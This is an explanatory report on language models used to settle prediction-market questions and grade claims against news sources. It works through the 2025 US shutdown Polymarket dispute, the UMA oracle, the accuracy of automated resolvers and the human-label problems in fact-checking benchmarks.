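# Language Models as Judges of What Happened: Settling Questions and Claims from News Sources

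## What does it mean to let a language model decide what happened?

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. Researchers and companies now give such programs news articles and a question about the recent past, such as whether a bill became law by Friday, and treat the reply as the answer. People did this job before language models existed, since anyone who runs a forecasting contest or a betting exchange needs somebody to announce which side was right once the date has passed. At Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on events, an operations team checks outcomes against sources fixed in advance and passes unclear cases to a committee, as Kota (2026) explains in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*.

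The resolver is the person, committee or AI system that does this work. It applies written rules, called the resolution criteria, which specify what makes the answer Yes or No, by what date and according to which sources. Its output, the verdict, can be Yes, No, that the question has no valid answer (an annulment), or that it is too early to say. For example, according to ChainSecurity's *UMA Sports Oracle*, an audit of a program that settles bets on games, the program returns one special value when a cancelled game leaves no possible answer and another when somebody has proposed a result too soon. A resolver can also abstain, declining to answer on the evidence it has and leaving the question for later or for a person.

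Verdicts have four main uses. Contest organisers use them to score forecasters, and exchanges use them to pay out bets. Publishers and researchers use them to check written statements, through claim graders that label each statement as supported, contradicted or left undecided by sources. Developers also use them to train models, by rewarding a model when its answer matches the verdict.

### One question, from the event to the verdict

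The US government shutdown of 2025 is a useful example because people lost large sums betting on it even though hardly anyone disputed the facts. The shutdown began on October 1, after Congress failed to pass funding. On Polymarket, a blockchain-based exchange, traders could bet on the date it would end. A contract on the right date paid $1 and the others paid nothing.

Struct, a site that lists trades, carries a copy of the rule. The answer was the first calendar date, in Eastern time, on which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, announced that the government "is not shut down due to a lapse in appropriations". The rule named one resolution source, OPM's Operating Status page. Polymarket relies on people to settle its contracts, but a model settling this one would have received the same rule and evidence and faced each step below.

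The shutdown ended on November 12, when President Trump signed the funding bill. Officials reported it first. That same day, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Reopening Departments and Agencies* that the new law "ends the shutdown" and that they should open their offices on November 13.

Bloomberg Law's *White House Orders Furloughed Workers to Return to Work Thursday* (2025) is time-stamped 3:40 am UTC on November 13, which was 10:40 pm on November 12 in Washington. A resolver that took the date at the top of the page as the date of the event would be off by a day.

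Retrieval is the step in which a system searches for documents and passes some of them to the model. Kota built one such system for an experiment. It put each question into a fixed search phrase, retrieved at most ten sources and excluded anything published more than a day after the question's resolution date. The model could not consider anything the search missed. A search can also return a page that is plainly wrong. Daily Planet DC (2025) reported that Trump signed the bill "late Tuesday", but he signed it on November 12, a Wednesday.

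The resolver next has to check that a source is admissible, meaning that the criteria allow its use. The Polymarket rule admitted the OPM page, so on a strict reading neither Vought's memo nor a newspaper could settle the matter. Other exchanges admit different sources. Kalshi's *GOVTSHUTLENGTH*, a set of terms for bets on how long a shutdown lasts, puts the budget office and OPM first. The resolver can turn to seven news organisations, including Reuters and Politico, only if the two agencies have published no timely guidance or contradict each other. Even then, a report that the government has "reopened" must also mention restarted operations or restored funds.

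The next step is reading. Since October 1 the OPM page had carried a notice, preserved in OPM's *Operating Status Archives* (2025), that "due to a lapse in appropriations" operations varied by agency. *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* (Squiffs and Capozzalo, 2025) reports that OPM did not update the page until November 13. Applying the criteria was then simple. The rule depended on when OPM updated the page, so the verdict for November 12 was No.

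A verdict may not be final. Polymarket lets anyone dispute a proposed outcome, and Kalshi reserves the right to open a review before it pays out.

### What happened, what the criteria required, what the source showed

The law that ended the shutdown took effect when it was signed on November 12. But the criteria made the answer depend on an announcement by one agency, and the named source showed the old notice until the next day.

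Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thinks something failed. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, an essay on the site of the investment firm a16z crypto, he writes that traders who had correctly predicted the date lost their bets because of a website administrator's delay. Squiffs and Capozzalo have less sympathy for the traders, because the rule was public and Polymarket had put a large blue "Read the rules" banner on the market. Both descriptions are fair. The resolver applied the rule correctly, but the rule was a poor match for what many traders believed they were betting on.

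This difference matters when a model replaces the resolver. A model that answered "November 12" because nearly every article it found gave that date would have been right about what happened but would have resolved the question incorrectly. Hall proposes locking in the model, its prompt and its permitted sources before trading starts, so that traders know how the question will be decided. That could well make verdicts more predictable, but it would not have helped the losing side here, since a model bound to the same rule and page should also have answered November 13.

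Other question writers used different rules for the same shutdown. Good Judgment Open's *When will the US federal government shutdown fully end?* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, defined the end as the moment funding legislation became law, and the site closed the question with an end date of November 12. Its answer options were also wide, and the correct one ran from November 3 to November 17, so a doubt about one day could not change the result. A contract on a later shutdown, listed by Accrue, takes the end date from the signing of the bill, which would have given November 12 here. Kalshi checks at 10 am each day and counts a shutdown as having lasted X days only once it has been in effect at X+1 checks in a row. Under that rule, a shutdown in effect from the morning of October 1 through the morning of November 12, and over by the next morning's check, lasted 42 days. Counting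 calendar days, including both the first and the last, gives 43.

Even "the website changed on November 13" leaves room for dispute about the date. On November 12, Hinton (2025), an associate director of OPM, wrote to federal personnel chiefs in *Employee Pay, Leave, Benefits, and Other Human Resources Programs* that the president had signed legislation restoring appropriations. A trader could argue that this memo, though it was not on the named page, counts as an OPM announcement under the first sentence of the rule. Another sentence names the page as the source, and excluding the memo seems the better reading, but a resolver still has to choose between the two.

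OPM's own log, *Federal Government Operating Status in the Washington, DC, Area*, lists the start and end of each notice. It gives the end of the shutdown notice as one second past 11 pm on November 12, an hour before the deadline that decided the bets. The log does not show when somebody entered that time, and press accounts from that night say the old notice was still up at midnight. The log also has no separate notice of reopening, and its next entry is an office closure from January 2026. A model judging the question months later from the log alone could reasonably reach the opposite verdict from the one on which the bets were paid.

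For this reason, "ground truth" here means the answer that people treat as correct when they score forecasts, claims or models. It may differ from what happened. In Kota's experiment, the ground truth was Kalshi's own settlement of each question. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) compared models' answers with the outcomes of disputed Polymarket contracts. A high score in that comparison means that a model agreed with the recorded outcome, which is good evidence about the event only if the settlement was sound.

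### How deciding differs from forecasting

Kota distinguishes resolving a question from forecasting it, two tasks that are easily confused because many of these questions start as forecasting questions. A forecaster assigns probabilities to events that are still uncertain. The main test is calibration, meaning that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. A resolver has to determine whether a past event occurred, given the available evidence and a particular set of criteria. Kota considers this closer to fact verification, as in FEVER, a benchmark in which a system retrieves evidence for a claim and then classifies the claim.

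Forecasting and resolving also differ in which documents they can use. A fair test of a forecaster excludes every document written after the forecast. A resolver needs those later documents, and it has to work out whether each one describes the event or only anticipates it. An article from the morning of November 12 reporting that the shutdown would probably end that day is useful to a forecaster, but it doesn't prove to a resolver that the shutdown ended.

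The trading on November 12 shows the difference between a forecast and a finding. A contract's price is in effect a forecast of the verdict. According to Squiffs and Capozzalo, the price for "November 12" peaked at 97%, fell to 72% by 11 pm and was at 1% after midnight. Perhaps 97% was a defensible forecast when traders made it, but a resolver asked at 11 pm, with the old notice still up, should have answered "too early" whatever the odds. A language model can produce a fluent answer either way. If its search finds nothing decisive, it may report what probably happened, and the user may have no sign that the answer is only a forecast.

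### What a wrong verdict costs

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on who relies on it. When a model grades claims, a wrong verdict leads readers to believe a false statement or reject a true one, and in the second case it also labels a writer's correct sentence as false. When verdicts are used to train a model, the harm is harder to see. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, so a verdict that rewards a mistake makes the model more likely to repeat it. Scattered errors may do little more than add noise, but errors that mostly go in one direction teach the model the same bias.

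For forecasters the cost shows up in the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with Yes coded as 1 and No as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to Yes on question i, and oᵢ is the outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens. The final crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open gave 89% to the window that contained November 12. Treated as a single Yes-or-No question (the site's own scoring of a question with several windows may differ), that forecast scores (0.89 − 1)² = 0.012. If the resolver had wrongly recorded No, it would have scored (0.89 − 0)² = 0.792, far worse than 0.25. Because the penalty grows with confidence, a wrong verdict does the most harm to the scores of forecasters who were most confident in the correct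 answer.

In betting, a verdict immediately moves money from one person to another. ChainCatcher's *A $500,000 lesson* (2025), a report in the cryptocurrency trade press, describes one trader who lost more than $500,000 on the November 12 contract and another who had read the rule, bought the other side at about seven cents that evening, and made over $100,000. That verdict followed the rule, but a mistaken one would move money in the same way, and the people who stand to gain have a reason to tamper with whatever source the resolver will read.

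### The optimistic oracle

Programs on a blockchain cannot look up the news, so a blockchain-based exchange needs a trusted mechanism, called an oracle, to bring in the outcome of an event. Polymarket uses an oracle run by the UMA protocol. It is called optimistic because it accepts a proposed answer unless someone puts down a deposit to dispute it. Polymarket's documentation describes the procedure.

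1. Anyone may propose an outcome, and has to post a deposit to do so, typically $750. A proposer who turns out to be wrong, or too early, loses all of it.
2. A challenge period of two hours follows. If nobody objects, the outcome stands, and the proposer gets the deposit back with a reward.
3. To object, a challenger posts an equal deposit. The first challenge cancels the round and opens a new one with a fresh proposal.
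4. A second challenge sends the question to a vote of people who hold UMA's token, after 24 to 48 hours in which anyone can submit evidence in UMA's chat channels. UMA requires 65% agreement. Short of that, the vote rolls over to another round.

Voters whose answer loses forfeit part of their stake, which should push them towards the answer they expect others to find correct. Traders have still complained about the arrangement, and Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) reported a growing backlash. UMA limits the oracle to matters that voters can check against public, credible evidence, so they work from the same kind of published reports that a model would read.

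Few questions reach a vote. Kota estimates that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed, and by UMA's count 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. So the verdict is nearly always the first proposer's answer, which stands because nobody paid to contest it within the challenge period. The low dispute rate may mean that the proposals are good, or that nobody finds it worth $750 to check them on small contracts. A model can both propose and check answers cheaply. UMA has built a bot for resolving questions, OOTruthBot, which Kota says costs roughly half a cent per question.

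## How do automated resolvers of forecasting questions work, and how often are they right?

OOTruthBot is one of several automated resolvers with published test results. The share of verdicts that testers counted as right ranges from 71% to 97% across the tests, but the tests differ too much to rank the systems by these numbers. In some tests, people looked up the answers, while in others researchers compared the verdicts with outcomes already recorded by an exchange or a vote.

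### How the systems are built

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, used language models to write forecasting questions and resolve them a few months later. The researchers wanted a large set of questions for comparing AI forecasters, and people are slow at writing and resolving them.

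The accuracy figures depend on how the team chose the questions. In autumn 2025 the team gathered 2,500 texts, most of them news articles, and had models turn them into 14,073 questions about the rest of the year. Agents, meaning models that can search the web and open pages over several steps, then graded each question. The team kept only questions that got the top grade for quality, clear wording and how easily another agent could resolve them. Removing duplicates left 1,499. The accuracy figures therefore exclude questions that a system similar to the resolver had rated as hard to settle.

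Resolution took place between January 15 and 22, 2026, at least two weeks after the last deadline, in these steps:

1. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro research the question separately. Two get the same prompt and the third gets a different one.
2. If all three agree, their answer is the verdict.
3. If they disagree, a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, breaks the tie. It can overrule the majority.

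The prompt tells the agent to read the resolution criteria extremely literally and to keep looking for the source they name, even if a search snippet already suggests an answer. The agent also has to write an argument that would convince somebody who had just lost a bet on the question, list its links and searches, and point out where it might have gone wrong. This makes mistakes easier for a person to find.

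According to UMA's announcement of its bot (2025), a router chooses between two main solvers based on the type of question. One searches the web through Perplexity, an AI search service. The other writes code to fetch figures from a data provider, such as a token's price from the crypto exchange Binance. Another component, the overseer, checks the answer for signs of made-up information and can send the question back with a note on what went wrong.

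The overseer also compares the answer with the market price, which is a questionable shortcut. A bot that checks the price will probably agree with the eventual settlement more often, even if it reads the evidence no better, and it may be wrong when the traders are. On the evening of November 12, for example, the price of the shutdown contract implied that the losing answer was more likely.

In *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) tested a simpler system for Chainlink, which supplies outside data to blockchains. The system first rewrites the question with explicit dates, then collects the full text of the pages that an AI search service cites. A model then extracts an answer and writes out its reasoning. Rewriting the question improved accuracy because the model tended to lose track of whether a page was written before or after the event.

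Other designs restrict what the model can read. Kota gave three models the same search results for each question and did not let them search further, so that differences between them would come from their reasoning alone. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, limited their resolver to AskNews, a service that provides news articles with publication times. They avoided general search engines because a page can change after publication but keep its old date.

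CruxBench tests whether models can think of smaller questions that would help to answer a big one. For example, knowing whether AI data-centre investment will fall within six months might help to predict whether a recession is coming. Usually nobody bets on these smaller questions, so the benchmark needs its own resolver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the articles and decides whether the question can be resolved, whether the answer is Yes or No, and when there was enough evidence to tell. Claude Sonnet 5 checks that timing.

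### What people found when they checked the verdicts

Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve a random sample of 100 of the 1,499 questions. Each question took the expert 13 minutes on average, even with help from AI. The expert disagreed with the system on four questions. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions had no valid answer, so the system should have annulled them.

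Four errors in 100 could come from a system with a true error rate somewhat above or below 4%. To estimate the rate, Bosse and colleagues assumed beforehand that every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, and then updated on the sample. With k errors in n checks, this method gives

estimated error rate = (k + 1) / (n + 2) = 5/102 ≈ 4.9%

with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Across all 1,499 questions, that would mean anywhere from about 24 to about 147 wrong verdicts. It also matters that about 71% of the system's verdicts were No. A program that answered No every time, without reading anything, would have given the same verdict on seven questions out of ten.

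The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. Even the two with identical prompts disagreed on 70, and each differed from the third agent on about 100. Opus, the tiebreaker, sided with the majority 74% of the time. Disagreement is a useful warning of possible error, and Kota proposes sending these questions to a person. But the tiebreaker runs only when the agents disagree, so it can't catch a mistake that all three make.

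The agents had trouble with web forms, content that loads only after a click, and long PDFs. One question asked whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its list under either of two executive orders. The reliable way to answer is to use OFAC's own database, but the Gemini agents relied on ordinary search results and got it wrong.

Some of this depends on the model. Another question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its website between October 15 and December 31. Gemini opened the current page, found a "last updated" date inside that period, and answered. But an update during the period doesn't show that the grants were added then. Depending on its prompt, Opus either recognised that it could not verify the answer or looked up old copies of the page in the Wayback Machine's web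 archive.

Dai and colleagues also had people check their resolver, on about 20 questions from each of the eight models in their benchmark. Its Yes or No answer was right 96.9% of the time, which would be about five mistakes in 160. When the answer was right, the date was also right 95.7% of the time, so the resolver got both right on 92.6% of the questions. The checkers searched for the answers themselves, but they also reviewed the resolver's reasoning. A persuasive explanation may have made them less likely to notice an error, so 96.9% could be slightly too high. The sample is also too small to show that this resolver is better than FutureSearch's.

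### Scores against recorded outcomes

Checking answers by hand is slow, so larger tests compare them with the exchanges' own settlements. Vass and colleagues ran their system, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket. It matched the recorded outcome 89.3% of the time overall, including 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics.

The system struggled with questions about counting or ordering events, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. Reporters rarely publish such counts, so the system would have to find all the tweets and add them up. UMA's bot had the same difficulty with "mention markets", bets on whether or how often somebody will say a word. To settle how often Donald Trump said "steel mill" at a rally, it had to find the right video, get a usable transcript and count the mentions. It was right on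 72% of these markets (excluding those that resolved as too early), compared with 99.3% of markets on sports and asset prices.

Kota tested models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, choosing ones that closed in May 2025 or later so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. DeepSeek-V3 got 82.4% right and Llama-3.3-70B got 81.2%. An OpenAI model got 82.3%, but it is unclear which one, because the methods section lists GPT-5 Nano and the results tables list GPT-4o. Always answering No would have scored 59%.

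A vote among the three models, weighted by each model's confidence, reached 83.4% accuracy. The gain is small because the models were often wrong on the same questions. Having the models debate made the results worse. The table gives the weighted vote's accuracy in the larger categories.

| Category | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 92.9% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
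| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
| Mentions | 52 | 80.8% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.4% |
| Crypto | 59 | 66.1% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

The result for companies is not much better than a coin toss, though it is a rough estimate based on 50 questions. The 1,189 questions also overlap, since they come from 703 markets. For example, a single market about which company will go public becomes a separate question for each company. Counting each market once gives an accuracy of 81.9%. In 67 of the 486 markets with more than one question, the vote got some questions right and others wrong.

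Some errors came from misreading the question. One question was whether "Star" appears on Taylor Swift's album *The Life of a Showgirl*, and the criteria made clear that this meant the word in the lyrics. One model interpreted "Star" as a performer's name and answered No, with a stated confidence of 0.75. The other two interpreted the question correctly but reported that the word was missing from the lyrics in their sources. Kalshi had settled the question as Yes.

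### Questions without a Yes or No

Kota's models had to answer Yes or No every time, and the prompt told them to use their best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous. This pushes a model to guess, and a wrong guess looks the same as any other verdict. Kota suggests letting models abstain in future versions.

FutureSearch's resolver could annul a question but rarely did. In the sample of 100, the expert annulled three questions, one because the government shutdown had stopped collection of the data and two because the admissible sources never published what the question asked for. The resolver annulled one of these three. Across all 1,499 questions it annulled only five. All five annulments came from Opus, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none.

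From the expert's sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of the questions should have been annulled, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. That is about 58 questions, or about 16 at the low end, so the system very probably gave a Yes or No to dozens of questions that had no valid answer. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to accept search snippets without checking whether the source is admissible. The prompt may also have contributed, since it calls for a resolution "to YES or NO" and mentions annulment only in its instructions for the supporting argument and the list of weaknesses.

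UMA's bot can answer Yes, No, "too early", or an even split, which pays both sides half. Over more than 3,000 markets, it was right about 78% of the time. The figure rises to about 95% without the even splits and "too early" cases. Those cases must therefore make up at least 18% of the total, and more if the bot got any of them right.

UMA attributes the gap to caution, because it designed the bot to answer only when it can fully defend the answer. If that is the explanation, many of the misses were probably delays, where the bot answered "too early" after the event had already happened. A delay is much less harmful than a false Yes, but both count as errors in the 78% figure. The 95% figure excludes deciding whether it is time to answer, which is part of a resolver's job.

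People get the timing wrong too. UMA says more than 80% of disputes are about a proposal that came too early. It has since let exchanges use an approved list of proposers, partly to reduce premature proposals (UMA, *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers*, 2025). In mid-2025, the bot was not making real proposals. It published its answers alongside those of the human proposers, and UMA wanted people to keep the final decision.

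CruxBench's resolver declined to answer more often than FutureSearch's did. The eight models wrote 2,344 questions between them, and the resolver found 2,152 resolvable, which leaves about 8% without an answer. Dai and colleagues sorted 50 of the unresolvable questions by cause:

- For half of them, the data was missing or out of reach. One question was about a crypto company's revenue on a single day, which a live dashboard displayed but no news article recorded.
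- Another 32% depended on something that is hard to observe. To answer No to whether at least two women would appear on *Time* covers in a given period, the resolver would have to check every cover.
- The remaining 18% had a timing problem, such as an official report that came out after the question's deadline.

These refusals seem reasonable, given that the resolver read only news. But the 96.9% figure probably describes only the questions it chose to answer.

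### Agreement with UMA's votes

Wen and colleagues chose 259 disputed Polymarket markets that later reached a final outcome. They asked five models to search the web and resolve each market three times, and took each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's outcome on 232 markets (89.6%), Qwen Max on 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 228. GPT-4o matched it on 203, and a version of GPT-4o built for web search came last with 185 (71.4%).

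A more consistent model was not always more accurate. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs on 86% of the markets, compared with 64% for the ordinary version, but the ordinary version agreed with UMA more often. The search results may also have included articles published after UMA's decision that gave the result. Wen and colleagues told the models to use only earlier information, but a prompt doesn't stop a search engine from returning later articles.

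Disputed markets are a small and unusual group. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counts 1,634 disputes in 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, about 1%. Many disputed questions are probably not among the hardest. If most disputes are about answers proposed too early, the questions may be simple once the event is over. That might help explain why the best models here scored higher than Kota's models did on ordinary Kalshi questions.

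How far agreement with UMA can differ from accuracy depends on how often UMA's outcomes are wrong. Suppose that 5% of them are, a figure chosen only for illustration. On a Yes-or-No question, a model that agrees with a wrong outcome is wrong, and a model that disagrees with a wrong outcome is right. Let A be the rate of agreement, v the share of outcomes that are wrong, and x the share of questions on which the outcome and the model are both wrong. Then

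accuracy = (A − x) + (v − x) = A + v − 2x

The first bracket covers questions on which the model agreed with a correct outcome, and the second covers those on which it disagreed with a wrong one. With an agreement rate A of 89.6% and v at 5%, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 84.6%, if it repeated all of UMA's mistakes, to 94.6%, if it avoided all of them.

If the model's mistakes were unrelated to UMA's, the accuracy would be about 94%. That seems too optimistic, because voters and models read many of the same news reports and a misleading report could easily fool both. UMA's mistakes also make the ranking of the models uncertain. Five percent of 259 markets is about 13, and only four markets separate the first model from the third.

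UMA states that its voters always converge on the truth. It compares the bot's 78% with 98.2% for humans, which is the share of proposals that nobody disputed and so doesn't measure how many were right.

Some of the votes may be unreliable. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that found some token holders were voting on markets they had bet on. The Substack essay *Polymarket Isn't a Prediction Market for the Real World* describes a market on whether a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein would be released by May 8, 2026. According to the essay, the result flipped from Yes to No between two votes, with no new evidence, after Polymarket issued a clarification that nobody had directly authenticated the note. A model that had read the original rule and answered Yes would be marked wrong in a test like Wen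 and colleagues'.

Some disputes are about the meaning of a word. Wen and colleagues describe a market with more than $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders argued over whether that was a suit. UMA's voters decided it was not. When a model's answer differs from a decision like this, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

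### Why the headline figures differ

| Test | Questions | Selection | Answer key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosse and colleagues | 100 of 1,499, written by models | Kept about one candidate in nine | An expert | 96% |
| Dai and colleagues | About 160, written by models | Resolver could decline | Human checkers | 96.9% |
| Vass and colleagues | 1,660 from Polymarket | Over $100,000 in trading | Polymarket's settlements | 89.3% |
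| UMA | Over 3,000, mainly Polymarket | All, or without early and evenly split cases | Recorded resolutions | 78%, or 95% |
| Kota | 1,189 from Kalshi | Closed in May 2025 or later | Kalshi's settlements | 81–82% |
| Wen and colleagues | 259 from Polymarket | Disputed, then resolved | UMA's outcomes | 71–90% |

The mix of questions alone can move a score by several points. Chainlink's system scored 99.7% on sports questions and 84.3% on political ones. It would score 92.0% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 85.8% on a test with nine political questions for every sports question. People also disagree less about sports. According to *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, disputes arose in 0.15% of markets that relied on an official sports source, compared with 1.01% of those with no identifiable source.

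The choice of questions can make a test easier in less obvious ways. Vass and colleagues used only markets with more than $100,000 in trading. As Kota points out, those markets are about events with plenty of news coverage, and the test also did not exclude events that GPT-4o might have known about from training.

Retrieval may matter as much as the choice of model. A token's price at a given hour is easy to get from an exchange, but a web search tends to return commentary, forecasts and prices from other days. This probably explains much of the difference between UMA's 99.3% on sports and asset prices, where the bot could fetch the data with code, and Kota's 66.1% on crypto, where the models had only web pages. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ. An earlier UMA prototype that scraped web pages reached only about 60%, though the models also improved between the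 two versions. UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025) names data retrieval as the biggest obstacle.

A resolver's accuracy also depends on when it searches. FutureSearch's agents searched at least two weeks after the last deadline, so they could read official figures and corrections that would have come out too late for Kota's one-day cut-off. The low scores in Kota's test therefore reflect both the search setup and how well the models read their sources.

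The age of the models may matter too. Apart from CruxBench, which dates from September 2026, these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably misread fewer questions, but they would still lack the answer if the search missed the only page containing it.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the answer key, because an exchange's settlement can depend on a choice that its rules leave open. A Kalshi market on the top AI model of the month required the model to be "top-ranked" on April 30, 2026, but didn't specify a leaderboard. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI betting strategies, excluded this market because the result depended on which ranking Kalshi decided to use. A resolver tested on such a question could read a reputable leaderboard correctly and still be marked wrong.

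## How well do language models grade written claims against sources?

A claim grader does much the same work as a resolver, but it starts from an existing sentence that has no resolution criteria. The grader has to work out what the sentence asserts, as of what date, and what evidence would count against it. Good models usually choose the same label as careful readers when they are given a clear statement and the right passage. They do worse when they have to find the passage themselves, or when the correct label is "not enough evidence". Professional fact-checkers also disagree quite often, which makes graders hard to score.

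### From a sentence to a label

Most systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the text into single claims, and drop opinions, hypotheticals and anything else that nobody could check.
2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader could understand it alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name and "yesterday" with a date.
3. Search for documents, using the claim itself or questions derived from it.
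4. Compare the claim with the passages that the search returned.
5. Label the claim as supported, contradicted or undecided. Some systems add a label for conflicting evidence.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that splitting text into separate claims helps because a false detail is easy to miss among correct ones. Its system copies each claim word for word so that the model can't silently correct a mistake before checking it. But a copied claim may contain a pronoun, such as "he", without showing who it refers to, so other systems rewrite the claims.

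One sentence about bets on the 2025 shutdown reads, "Traders who bet on November 12 lost because OPM did not update its page until the next day, after Trump had signed the bill." Splitting and rewriting it gives three claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket traders who bet that the 2025 US government shutdown would end on November 12 lost. | The trade press described a trader who lost more than $500,000 this way. | Supported |
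| OPM did not update its Operating Status page until November 13, 2025. | Press accounts agree, but OPM's own log ends the shutdown notice just after 11 pm on November 12. | Conflicting |
| Trump signed the funding bill before OPM updated the page. | By 10:40 pm on November 12, a news story was reporting the order to return to work that followed the signing. | Supported |

A grader that found only the press accounts would label the second claim supported, and one that found only the log would probably label it contradicted. Splitting the sentence into claims also removes the word "because", so the absurd sentence "OPM did not update its page until the next day because traders had lost" would yield nearly the same claims and labels.

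*The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses this loss by comparing the evidence with the full claim again after splitting it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead grades whole sentences, and a sentence fails if any part of it does. This preserves the meaning, but the label no longer shows which part failed.

Splitting a sentence into claims can also lose its attribution. "The budget director told agencies that the law ended the shutdown" is a claim about a memo, and a careless split turns it into a claim about the law. Rewriting a sentence to stand alone is risky when its meaning is ambiguous. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticises an earlier method for making the model choose a reading anyway, partly from what it learned in training. A prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) instead allows the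 answer "Cannot be decontextualized".

### Benchmarks and the best scores

FEVER (2018) tested whether a system could find the right Wikipedia sentences and label a claim written by annotators as supported, refuted or lacking evidence. FActScore (2023) measures the share of individual facts in model-written text that a knowledge source supports. SAFE (2024) similarly checks individual facts, but against the open web. It sends Google a series of queries about each fact and judges the fact from the search snippets.

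AVeriTeC (2023) contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). It has a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, and the evidence had to be available before the claim was made. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on 1,000 newer claims, in which systems had to run on a single graphics card and average no more than a minute per claim. The winning system scored 33.17%, but a correct verdict earned credit only if the system had also retrieved more than half of the facts in the reference evidence. According to *ClaimCheck*, an earlier system, HerO, got 75.2% of verdicts right on an older AVeriTeC set without that evidence requirement. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 61% on that set.

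No competing system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. Some teams never used the labels for such claims. This lowered their scores only slightly, because about 72% of the test claims were refuted and only 6% had either label. People also reviewed a sample of about 200 verdicts along with the retrieved evidence. Where they thought the evidence was insufficient, the system had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time.

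Newer systems that read whole documents do much better. Huang and colleagues built one, DeepFact-Eval, to check AI-written research reports. It summarises the documents it finds, asks follow-up questions about each, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence. It labelled 87.2% of claims correctly with GPT-5 and 83.4% with the older GPT-4.1. SAFE scored 55.9% with GPT-4.1, which is lower than the roughly 59% that calling every claim supported would have scored, based on the dataset's counts. The snippets SAFE read often lacked the relevant detail, and it then tended to call the claim unsupported.

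The 87.2% probably overstates DeepFact-Eval's performance somewhat, because experts had revised the benchmark's labels earlier in the project after reading arguments from DeepFact-Eval and other AI systems. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can tune a benchmark to the tendencies of the systems that proposed them.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separated search errors from judgment errors. They gave a small model (9 billion parameters) 293 claims from FEVER, a harder sequel to FEVER, and AVeriTeC. When the model searched small collections of the annotators' evidence, it judged 81%, 74% and 65% of the claims correctly, respectively. When it searched all of Wikipedia, or the full set of archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan further searches did not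 recover the lost accuracy.

The system made mistakes even when it had the evidence it needed. In the easy condition it answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that were supported or refuted, and for 33 of them the model had been given the complete evidence. The model itself abstained in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18 it gave a verdict, but an automatic safety rule overturned it. For example, the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule then found no supporting passage and changed the answer to "not enough information". A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. To someone who saw only the final labels, they would all look like failures to find the evidence.

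### How reliable are the human labels?

These scores all assume that the people who labelled the test claims got them right. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets in which the task is to decide whether a document supports a statement. Four models labelled every example. The researchers then picked out the cases in which a model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that passed three automated checks. That left 344 examples for people to inspect:

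- In 117, or 6.7% of the whole set, the original label was wrong.
- In 159, or 9.1%, the right label was debatable.
- In 68, the model had made the mistake.

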